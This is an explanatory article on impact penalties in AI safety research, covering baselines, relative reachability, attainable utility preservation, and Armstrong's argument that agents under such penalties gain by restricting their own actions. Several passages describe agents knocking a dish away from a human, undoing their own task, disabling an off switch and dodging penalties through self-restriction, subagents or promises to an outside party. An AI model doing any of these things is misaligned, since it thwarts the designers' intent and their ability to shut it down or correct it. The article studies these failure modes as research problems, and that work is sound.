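# Time inconsistency in impact penalties measured against inaction and initial-state baselines

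## How impact penalties work and why the baseline matters

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has moved the world from a reference point, called the baseline. Researchers began developing these penalties around 2017 to discourage agents from doing damage that no designer had thought to forbid. The baseline can be the state in which the agent started or a prediction of what the world would be like if the agent had done nothing, and the choice affects the agent's incentives. In July 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that these penalties can also make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning willing to give up reward now to limit its own choices later.

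This kind of damage is called a side effect. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact on the environment that the agent does not need for its objective. In a common example, a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function does not cover vases, so the robot walks into it, although it could have gone around. A designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but cannot list everything a robot might break. Impact penalties are meant to discourage side effects without requiring such a list.

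Language-model agents have similar trouble in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, since the rate among runs that met the user's goal falls to 4.1% on unambiguous tasks.

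### States, rewards and values

Work on impact penalties uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action a in state s. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action.

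The discount factor γ is a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps is worth 8.1 now. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows the best policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy afterwards.

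The noop, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing for one time step, as if the agent were switched off. Its meaning is clear in a toy world, but Krakovna conceded on AXRP that in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined".

### The general formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward as

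r(s, a) − β·d(s; s′)

The first term is the task reward. In the second, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state at the same moment, and d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the two states into a number. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of deviation.

An impact penalty can still allow damage that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. Suppose the robot gains 1 unit of reward by taking the short path through the vase and 50 by making an omelette, and that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5. Any penalty weight β between 2 and 100 makes the robot walk round the vase and still cook the omelette. A ban on irreversible acts would rule out making the omelette as well as breaking the vase.

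The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, which helps with diagnosis because an unwanted incentive can often be traced to one or the other. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the side-effects literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of good performance. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat the penalty's coefficient as a further design decision, since setting it too low permits the damage and setting it too high stops the agent from acting at all.

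### Three baselines

The simplest option is the initial-state baseline, which always sets s′ to s₀, the state in which the agent started. It works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, it also penalizes the agent for changes caused by other people and natural processes, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. Researchers call this interference. In the Sushi environment of Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a human, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the human eats the sushi, no state in which the sushi exists can be reached, and the agent is penalized for this. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the human gets it.

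The inaction baseline removes that motive. With this baseline, s′ is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. Krakovna credits the idea to a 2017 paper on low-impact AI by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in which the baseline is a world where nobody ever turned the system on. Later work mostly uses an unbroken series of noops instead.

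The inaction baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes the result of its own task. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it over the edge. In the baseline, the vase breaks. If the agent rescues the vase at step 3 of a 20-step episode and then stays put, it is penalized for the rest of the episode because the vase is still intact. It scores higher if it collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to the designer rewarding the agent for lifting the vase but not for the vase being intact, which was the reason for the task.

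*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid this. The baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Because the comparison restarts from the agent's current situation at every step, the agent is penalized for an effect only once, when it causes it, and a noop is never penalized. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so breaking it would not reduce the penalty. The agent is also not penalized when the human eats the sushi, because that happens whether or not the agent's last action was a noop.

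### What counts as deviation

An obvious deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back from the current state to the baseline. To state it, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, E is the expected value, and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability. If γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has reachability 0.729. The agent's current state has reachability 1, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. If γᵣ = 1, only the chance of ever reaching y matters. Because R takes the maximum over policies, it measures how well the agent could reach y if it tried its best, whether or not it intends to.

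The unreachability of the baseline, 1 − R(s; s′), fails as a penalty because it does not distinguish large damage from small. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the baseline becomes unreachable, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent that has already broken one vase therefore incurs no further penalty for breaking more.

Relative reachability repairs this by looking at every state:

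d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much less reachable each state is from the current state than from the baseline, with gains counted as zero. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the state with both intact, the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken one vase, it can no longer reach two of them (both intact, and only the other broken), so with γᵣ = 1 the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks the second vase, it can reach only the state with both broken, and the penalty rises to 3/4.

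Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, the method of Turner and colleagues, asks how well the agent could pursue various goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, reward functions that the agent has no instruction to pursue, each with its own Q-function Qᵢ. The penalty for action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's total reward is

R(s, a) − λ·PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

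Here λ plays the role of β. Dividing by SCALE requires positive auxiliary rewards and keeps the penalty from depending on their arbitrary units. For example, if two auxiliary rewards have values of 4 and 6 after a noop, and an action changes them to 5 and 3, the penalty is 1 + 3 = 4 and the scale is 10. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses about 0.27. Relative reachability would ignore the gain from 4 to 5. Turner and colleagues count gains deliberately because an agent that escapes correction by its designers has become more able to pursue almost any goal.

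AUP is designed for the likely case that designers get the reward function wrong and want to correct it later. An agent that has preserved its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals has probably preserved its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody listed it. The term Qᵢ(s, ∅) in the formula is the stepwise inaction baseline, and Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents the other baselines as replacements for it.

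Both measures belong to one family, which Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ·f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

For relative reachability, x runs over the states, Vₓ(s) is the reachability of x from s, each weight wₓ is 1/|S|, and f counts losses and ignores gains. For attainable utility, x runs over the auxiliary rewards, Vₓ(s) is the highest total the agent could obtain from s under that reward, and f is the absolute value. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, include AUP's division by SCALE in the weights. A designer can mix these parts, for instance by counting gains in reachability as well as losses. Every penalty in the family uses optimal values, so it depends on what the agent could do from a state rather than what it will do.

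### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise inaction baseline branches from the previous state at each step, so it can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is still whole. When it breaks, the baseline branches from a state in which the vase was already on its way to the edge, so the vase breaks in the baseline too. The comparison therefore never shows the breakage.

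An inaction rollout is a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. To detect the delayed effect, the designer computes one rollout from the state after the agent's action and another from the baseline state, then compares them. The vase breaks in the first rollout but stays on its shelf in the second.

Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later time step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a discounted average over all later steps,

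RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ·Vₓ(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k noops from s. Let Vₓ be 1 as long as the agent could still get the vase back intact and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.9 the rollout from the shelf has value 1, the rollout from the belt has value 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, and the agent pays for a difference of 0.81 at the moment it puts the vase down.

Rollouts require a model that can predict the result of inaction, and inaction is sometimes an odd assumption. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout allows it no further action, so it cannot plan its landing, and the penalty reflects a fall that would never occur. In driving, the assumption can instead hide a real side effect. On a winding road, a noop at any moment ends in a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent measured against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee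 in the car.

### The gridworld experiments

The evidence from this period comes from gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, which stores a value estimate for each state-action pair. Each agent trained for 9,000 episodes while its rate of random exploration fell from 1 to 0, then ran for another 1,000 episodes without exploration. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. The researchers tried eight values of β for every penalty in every world and kept the best, so a penalty that fails in the table below failed at all eight values.

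| World and deviation measure | Initial-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, relative reachability | interferes | desired behaviour | desired behaviour |
| Sushi, attainable utility | interferes | desired behaviour | desired behaviour |
| Vase, relative reachability, discounted | desired behaviour | offsets | desired behaviour |
| Vase, relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | desired behaviour | desired behaviour | desired behaviour |
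| Vase, relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | desired behaviour | offsets | desired behaviour |
| Vase, attainable utility, losses only | desired behaviour | mixed | desired behaviour |
| Vase, attainable utility, gains and losses | desired behaviour | offsets | desired behaviour |

On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the initial-state baseline reduced the Sushi score to 0. The undiscounted, losses-only measure avoids offsetting because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty that the agent could later remove. The researchers think the mixed result probably comes from incomplete learning. Unreachability passed Sushi with the initial-state baseline, but only by accident. The agent could not return to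 the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at 1 throughout and did not influence its choices.

Turner and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one design choice at a time, in five gridworlds. In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it back. In Damage, it can bump into a human. Correction involves an off-switch, and Offset repeats the example of the vase on the belt. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent should let it pass. Each agent had 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The variants looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

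Full AUP, with the stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, achieved the best outcome in all five. The initial-state variant failed Correction, and it failed Interference because it stopped the pallet. The inaction variant failed only Offset, where it rescued the vase, took the reward and put the vase back. An ordinary Q-learner with no penalty passed Offset and Interference but failed the other three, so interference and offsetting come from the penalty.

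Two groups found the same pattern with different implementations, so a programming error is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers built these worlds to expose faults they already had in mind. Krakovna and colleagues offered theirs as a proof of concept and said there might be bad incentives they had not considered.

The stepwise inaction baseline is still used. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each effect once and does not penalize inaction, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an extension of AUP among the five objectives of an agent meant to accept shutdown. In all five of Turner and colleagues' worlds, however, the agent always had the same five actions (up, down, left, right and ∅). It could not take any of them away from itself, and Armstrong's objection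 depends on an agent being able to do this.

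## Armstrong's example of an agent that restricts itself

Armstrong described an agent that can restrict itself in a July 2020 blog post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. The post responded to Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), published a few days earlier under the screen name Vika. Armstrong's title is slightly misleading, because the main example uses the stepwise inaction baseline and the two baselines in the title come up only near the end. When Armstrong first linked to the post, in a comment under Krakovna's, its web address still referred to the stepwise inaction baseline.

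### The definition and the money pump

Armstrong defines an agent as time-inconsistent between an earlier time t and a later time t′ if at t it would give up a positive amount of reward to constrain its possible choices at t′. An agent can meet this definition without changing its plans.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a more common definition than Armstrong's, under which a discount function is time-inconsistent if an agent that uses it changes its plans as time passes. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. The paper also describes an agent that looks only two steps ahead and can collect a reward that grows the longer it waits. At every step it plans to wait once more and then collect, so it never collects anything. An agent that foresees that it will change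 its plans may give up some reward to commit itself in advance, which would make it time-inconsistent by Armstrong's definition too. Among discounting methods that depend only on the length of the delay, only geometric discounting, which uses a constant γ, keeps plans stable.

Armstrong objects to time inconsistency because it allows money pumps, in which the environment extracts reward from an agent that gets nothing in return. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates this with a professor who has three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers associate to assistant and full to associate for the prestige, but assistant to full for the pay. A dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

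Armstrong (2011) raised the same worry in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, arguing that outsiders may exploit an agent whose preferences change predictably by trading with it before and after the change. The 2020 post makes an exception for game theory, where a player can gain by visibly giving up an option because opponents react to it. It makes another for anthropics, the study of reasoning about one's own place in the world, which deals with agents that have copies or lose their memories. Neither exception applies to a single robot in a world that does not respond to it.

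### Two buttons and a free action

The robot can move north, south, east or west, or do nothing. It earns a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button, which is eight steps from its starting square. The only auxiliary reward, p, is for the first time it stands on a red button, which is seven steps from the start.

A robot n steps from the red button could expect a discounted reward of pγⁿ if it tried to press the button. Under AUP, a move that changes the distance from n to m therefore incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|, because a noop would have left the robot at distance n. Moving away from the button incurs the same penalty as the reverse move towards it.

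The short route to the blue button passes three squares north of the red one. The robot's distance from the red button falls from 7 to 3 over the first four steps, and the penalties are p(γ⁶ − γ⁷), p(γ⁵ − γ⁶), p(γ⁴ − γ⁵) and p(γ³ − γ⁴). When they are added up, the middle terms cancel and leave p(γ³ − γ⁷). Over the last four steps the distance rises back to 7, which costs the same again. The total for the short route is

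rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷)

There is also a long route of 46 steps. It leads away from the red button until the robot is 30 steps from it, then comes back to a distance of 7 at the blue button. Its total is

rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰)

Armstrong then gives the robot a third option, which is to block itself from moving south for the next n turns, with n greater than 30. Setting the block takes no time and does not itself reduce the robot's reward. With the block set, the quickest way to the red button is to walk to the square three steps above it, wait for the block to expire and go south three times. That takes n + 3 turns instead of 7, so the robot incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) when it sets the block.

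After that it can walk the short route without further penalty. At each step, walking and doing nothing leave the red button equally far off, because in both cases the robot would have to wait for the block to expire. Once it reaches the blue button it stays there, and a noop costs nothing. The total is

rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³)

The post gives no values for these symbols. For illustrative values of γ = 0.8, p = 1, r = 2 and n = 31, the short route is worth about −0.27, the long route −0.42, the block followed by the short route +0.13, and staying put 0. The robot would therefore do nothing if it couldn't block the south move, but because it can, it blocks the move and then does its task. The same holds for any r between about 1.25 and 3.6. Below that range the robot stays put even if it can block itself, and above it the short route is worth taking even without the block.

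An outsider who controlled the block could get this robot to give up almost 0.13 for it. The comparison with the professor is inexact, because the professor pays $60 to get back a contract that was already in hand, whereas the robot gets a lower penalty that it could not have had otherwise. The exchange is worthwhile by the robot's own accounting, but the designer loses, having wanted the penalty to track effects on the world. A robot that makes the exchange walks over the same eight squares and presses the same button as one that takes the short route without the block.

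### Checking the arithmetic

Armstrong's argument requires only one case in which the robot would accept a loss to restrict itself, but it matters how special that case is. The following checks are not in his post.

The discount factor makes a difference. A long block beats the short route only if

3γ⁴ − γⁿ < 2

For n = 31, this is true when γ is below about 0.91. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996 by default in their gridworlds. At that value, the total penalty is 0.100 for the 31-turn block and 0.031 for the short route. When γ is close to 1, a penalty is nearly proportional to the number of steps by which the distance changes. The short route changes the distance by eight steps, four in and four out, while the block changes it by 27, from 7 to 34.

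The robot can avoid this with a shorter block. The shortest block that makes the entire walk penalty-free lasts 12 turns. Imposing it incurs a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵), which is better than taking the short route for every γ below 1, though only slightly when γ is near 1.

A six-turn block has a clearer advantage there. Setting it moves the red button from 7 turns away to 9, for a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ⁹). The first five steps of the walk add no penalty, because the time left on the block determines how soon the robot could reach the button, and that time runs down equally whether the robot walks or waits. Over the last three steps the block no longer matters, and the distance to the button rises from 4 to 7, which adds a penalty of p(γ⁴ − γ⁷). The total penalty for the trip is p(γ⁴ − γ⁹), which is less than the short route's 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) for every γ below 1.

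Another problem is that Armstrong discounts the reward but not the penalties. In AUP the penalty is part of the reward function, so the same discount applies to both. Discounting only the reward can itself make the robot change its plans, because the reward gains weight relative to the penalties as the robot gets closer. With r = 1 and γ = 0.8, for example, the robot values the last four steps of the short route at −0.13 from the start, but at +0.11 once it is halfway there. Lattimore and Hutter describe this ordinary kind of inconsistency, which could be mistaken for the effect Armstrong is trying to show.

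Discounting both removes that complication. With r = 2 again, and each penalty discounted according to when the robot acts, the short route is worth +0.03. The 31-turn block is still worth +0.13, because the robot incurs the penalty for it at the outset. The robot would now do its task even without a block, which removes the starkest part of the example. But it would still gain about 0.10 from being able to block itself first, even though its plans no longer change over time.

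The table gives the totals for r = 2 and p = 1.

| Option | Total penalty before discounting | γ = 0.8, only the reward discounted | γ = 0.8, both discounted | γ = 0.996, only the reward discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) | −0.27 | +0.03 | +1.905 |
| Long route | 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | −0.42 | −0.12 | +1.492 |
| 31-turn block, then short route | p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) | +0.13 | +0.13 | +1.837 |
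| 12-turn block, then short route | p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵) | +0.16 | +0.16 | +1.906 |
| Six-turn block, then short route | p(γ⁴ − γ⁹) | +0.06 | +0.21 | +1.917 |

In every column, at least one block does better than both unblocked routes. But at γ = 0.996 the gain is only 0.012 on a total of about 1.9, so even a small loss from setting the block could cancel it.

Armstrong also leaves out the division by SCALE in Turner and colleagues' formula. Restoring it makes the penalties in this world larger, and at γ = 0.8 and r = 2 the robot stays put whether or not it can block itself. The original pattern reappears with r = 5 and λ = 0.67, where the short route yields −0.37 and the 31-turn block yields +0.17.

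The assumption that the agent has a free action is more doubtful. A commenter on Armstrong's follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, asked whether an agent could ever have such an action if its model of the environment does not include it. But the block can still be worthwhile if the action is not free. If setting the block takes one turn, the reward arrives a step later. At γ = 0.8, with only the reward discounted, the 12-turn block is then worth +0.09 instead of +0.16, which is still better than staying put.

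Inaction rollouts do not help either if the comparison happens at a single later moment. If both branches wait five turns before the comparison, five turns of the block will have passed, so the robot only has to make the block five turns longer to get the same result as before.

### The inaction and initial-state baselines

Nothing in this gridworld moves on its own, so the inaction and initial-state baselines coincide. In both, the robot is still on its starting square, seven steps from the red button. The robot incurs a penalty of p|γ⁷ − γⁿ| at every step it spends at distance n from the button, whether or not it has just moved.

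On the short route the robot's distances are 6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. With γ = 0.8 and p = 1 the penalties add up to 1.04, and with r = 2 the total is −0.71. This total is worse than the one under the stepwise baseline, because the penalty applies to being near the red button as well as to approaching it.

Armstrong observes that the robot would do better if it made itself unable to reach the red button in fewer than seven turns. A lock on the south move that takes four turns to open would be enough. From any square on the short route, the robot would need four turns to be above the red button with the lock open, then three more to walk down to it. The lock would make no difference at the starting square, where the robot needs four turns to get above the button anyway. The penalty would then be zero along the whole route, and the robot would keep the full discounted reward of 0.34.

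Using the long block from the main example would be a mistake here, because it would put the red button much more than seven turns away, and the robot would be penalized for the difference at every step until the block had nearly expired. For a 31-turn block, those penalties total about 4.6. The robot gains under the stepwise baseline when walking and waiting leave it equally able to reach the red button, and under the other two baselines by staying exactly as able to reach it as it was at the start.

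A commenter under Armstrong's post agreed that all three baselines can produce this behaviour, and thought it might sometimes be welcome. If a task makes an agent better at many other things as a by-product, an agent willing to give something up to limit that gain might acquire a specialised ability instead of a general one, which is close to what the designers of AUP wanted.

### Blocking moves the robot would never make

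People usually restrict themselves because they expect to want something else later. Armstrong mentions leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment and the classic case of being tied to the mast to avoid swimming towards the sirens. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes an AI system that, for the same reason, constrains its future self to follow the current plan. Each restriction is useful because it changes what the later self does.

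Economists have also studied restrictions that change nothing about the final choice. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person who decides in the morning where to have lunch. The person wants a vegetarian meal, but a hamburger on the menu will be tempting at noon. They give a menu A the value

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

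Here u ranks the meals as the person would without temptation, and v measures how tempting each one is. Suppose u is 5 for the vegetarian meal and 2 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the vegetarian meal and 2 for the hamburger. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 5. A menu with both is worth 3, even though the person still orders the vegetarian meal, because resisting the hamburger subtracts 2. The person would therefore make some sacrifice to eat at a vegetarian restaurant. Gul and Pesendorfer stress that this is not dynamic inconsistency, since the person's preferences are the same in the morning and at noon.

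Armstrong's robot resembles this diner more than it resembles the sailor at the mast. An option it does not take lowers its total, so it benefits from removing that option. But while the diner is worse off whenever the hamburger is on the menu, a robot with the stepwise baseline is penalized for the red button only when its own actions make the button easier or harder to reach.

Armstrong ends the post by pointing out that the robot has no interest in going south to the red button. The block therefore removes only moves that the robot would never have made.

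## Why the penalty depends on what the agent could do

On 9 July 2020 Armstrong followed the first post with *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, which considers two possible causes of the incentive. One is that the stepwise inaction baseline resets every turn, and the other is that penalties such as AUP contain an optimization over the agent's own policies. Armstrong concludes that the optimization is responsible.

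### The action set inside the penalty

Armstrong writes the penalty as a function

f(μ, A, sₜ, s′ₜ)

where μ is the environment, A is the agent's action set, sₜ is the current state and s′ₜ is the baseline state. The argument turns on whether f really depends on A.

If the penalty did not depend on what the agent could do, it would be an ordinary reward function with a minus sign. The agent's actions do not affect the initial-state or inaction baseline, so with either one the penalty would depend only on the current state and, for the inaction baseline, on the time. With the stepwise baseline, the baseline state s′ₜ is the one reached from sₜ₋₁ by one noop, so the penalty would depend on sₜ₋₁ and sₜ. Many ordinary reward functions also depend on the move from one state to the next.

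An agent that maximizes an ordinary reward function cannot gain by shrinking its action set. Let G(π) be the total discounted reward of policy π, and let V(A) be the highest G among the policies that use only actions in A. If B is a subset of A, every policy available under B is also available under A, so V(B) ≤ V(A). This reasoning fails if the penalty depends on A, because removing an action then changes G as well as which policies are available. In Armstrong's gridworld, the 31-turn block raises the value of the short route from −0.27 to +0.13 in this way.

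A small change to the gridworld separates the two possible causes. Suppose the designer computes the penalty p|γⁿ − γᵐ| from the number of squares between the robot and the red button, instead of the number of turns the robot would need to get there. The two numbers agree as long as the robot can move freely, so the short route is still worth −0.27. But the robot no longer has a reason to set the 31-turn block, even though the baseline still resets every turn. With the block in place, the robot would need 34 turns to reach the button, but it is only seven squares away. Under the initial-state baseline, which never resets, the robot still profits from a four-turn lock on the south move.

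### Which measures depend on the action set

AUP depends on A because each Qᵢ is the value of following the best policy for an auxiliary reward, and the agent's actions determine which policies are available. Relative reachability and the simpler unreachability measure also depend on A, because both use the reachability of a state, which is a maximum over policies.

A plain distance between features of the world, such as the number of broken vases, does not depend on A. Turner and colleagues describe Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 proposal as minimizing change to such features, and contrast it with their own aim of preserving what the agent could achieve.

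Armstrong had already made the general point in February 2020, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The post is mostly about agents that avoid a penalty by building a second robot, but Armstrong notes that an agent can also avoid it alone. Because the penalty depends on the actions the agent could take later, the agent can evade it by restricting those actions, whether physically, through its programming or by closing off some possibility.

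A commenter on the follow-up post extended this to a penalty computed by an outside party that believes what the agent tells it. The agent could promise always to follow the lowest-penalty policy that still achieves its goals. If the outside party then left high-penalty actions out of its calculation, the agent would avoid the penalty by making the promise.

### Gains and losses

An agent that restricts itself can do less, so the effect on its penalty depends on whether the designer counts gains in ability, losses or both. The table shows this effect for Armstrong's gridworld with the stepwise baseline, using γ = 0.8, p = 1 and r = 2. "Best block" is the best of the 6-, 12- and 31-turn blocks, each followed by the short route.

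| Changes that incur a penalty | Short route, only the reward discounted | Best block, only the reward discounted | Short route, both discounted | Best block, both discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | −0.27 | +0.16 | +0.03 | +0.21 |
| Gains only | +0.03 | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.34 |
| Losses only | +0.03 | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.21 |

If the penalty counts only gains, the robot incurs no penalty for setting a block, and the block prevents the gains it would otherwise make by walking towards the red button. The robot keeps the full discounted reward of 0.34.

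If only losses count, the robot incurs a penalty for setting the block, but with Armstrong's discounting the block can still be worthwhile. If it doesn't set the block, the robot approaches the red button without a penalty, but its improved access then becomes part of the baseline. When it walks away, it incurs a penalty for losing an ability it did not have at the start. The block prevents the temporary gain and therefore the later loss. With this discounting, the 12-turn block beats the short route for any γ below about 0.89.

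The result reverses when the same discount applies to the reward and the penalties. The robot incurs the penalty for the block immediately, while the losses on the short route come in its last four steps and are discounted more. None of the three blocks then beats the short route at any γ below 1.

Under the inaction and initial-state baselines, a losses-only penalty is zero on the short route, because the robot starts seven steps from the red button and never gets farther away. A block therefore cannot reduce the penalty. More generally, if the designer computes the baseline's value with the original action set, shrinking the agent's action set can reduce what it could achieve but leaves the baseline's value unchanged, so a losses-only penalty stays the same or rises. In an example from *Subagents and impact measures*, a robot gives its only pair of legs to a second robot. The first robot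 can no longer reach the red button itself, and it incurs a penalty for the lost ability unless the second robot obeys its orders.

Relative reachability in its original form counts only losses, so it gives an agent less reason to restrict itself than AUP does. But Turner and colleagues also count gains because a losses-only penalty would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown.

Krakovna and colleagues observed this problem in a gridworld where the agent can disable an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents using the losses-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents using the versions that counted both losses and gains did not. The researchers also warned that counting both can hinder desirable changes.

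*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still defines AUP to penalize both increases and decreases in what the agent can do, arguing that this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve specific capabilities. Armstrong's robot is a counterexample to part of that claim. Under such a penalty, it manipulates its own ability to go south because doing so lowers the penalty.

### Restrictions as part of the state

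The main objection to Armstrong's account appears in a comment under *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. AUP gives the agent a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues say that the AUP reward defines a new Markov decision process with the same states, actions and transitions as the old one. In such a process with a constant discount factor γ, the best policy from a given state does not depend on when the agent gets there. The agent therefore has no reason to abandon its plan later, and normally no reason to restrict its own future actions.

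According to the comment, the discrepancy arises because Armstrong's block is outside the model. The state does not record the block, yet the block changes the penalty. A designer could add a state variable that records whether the action set is restricted. The reward would then be Markovian again, but it would depend on whether the agent has restricted itself, which is intuitively not what the designer wants.

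In the gridworld, the state would consist of the robot's square and the number of turns left on the block. The first step of the short route incurs a penalty of p(γ⁶ − γ⁷), or about 0.05, when no block is in place, and no penalty when the block has 31 turns left. Setting the block is then an ordinary action that leads to a state with better rewards.

The comment credits Armstrong's follow-up post with the same point. For any state s, Armstrong defines a second state that is identical except that trying to go south has the same effect as doing nothing. The agent then has the same action set in every state, so f does not need to mention A, and the agent is time-consistent by the earlier argument. It has no incentive to change its later self's action set, but it moves into a state where going south does not work. Because the two descriptions are almost completely equivalent, Armstrong calls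 such agents only "kinda" time-consistent and concludes that maximizing a reward does not guarantee time consistency in practice.

Any penalty passes the test on f if the designer records restrictions in the state, so whether A appears in the formula depends partly on notation. A better test is whether the penalty for the same physical behaviour changes when only the agent's options change. AUP and relative reachability fail this test in either notation because the block changes what the best policy can achieve, while a penalty based on the distance in squares passes in both.

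Armstrong's f has a single action set, but the penalty for setting the block, p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³), compares a robot that has lost the south move with one that still has it. Recording the restriction in the state also resolves this difficulty, because the available moves can then differ between the two sides of the comparison.

### Whether "time-inconsistent" is the right name

Economists usually use the term as Lattimore and Hutter do, for a plan that its maker will later want to abandon. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes this problem in people who plan their consumption over a period. Someone who foresees it can rule out the later options in advance, or choose the best plan among those they will follow. Discounting at a constant rate removes the conflict, and Strotz calls this the "harmony case".

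Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan can fail in this way even if the planner's objective never changes. Their example is a government that would prefer nobody to build houses in a flood plain. If people believed it would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Brendon and Ellison (2018), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, describe such a plan as optimal at first but not optimal to continue with.

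Like Armstrong's robot, this government would benefit from losing an option. The government would use its option, and people in the flood plain react because they expect it to. The robot would never go south, but being able to still affects its penalty, because AUP and relative reachability depend on what the robot could do.

The robot's plan also remains optimal while the robot carries it out, provided that the same discount applies to the reward and the penalties. Once the robot has set the 31-turn block, it gains nothing by changing course, because removing the block early would make the red button easier to reach, which would itself incur a penalty. Armstrong also describes time inconsistency informally as an agent having different preferences from its future self, which does not fit this robot.

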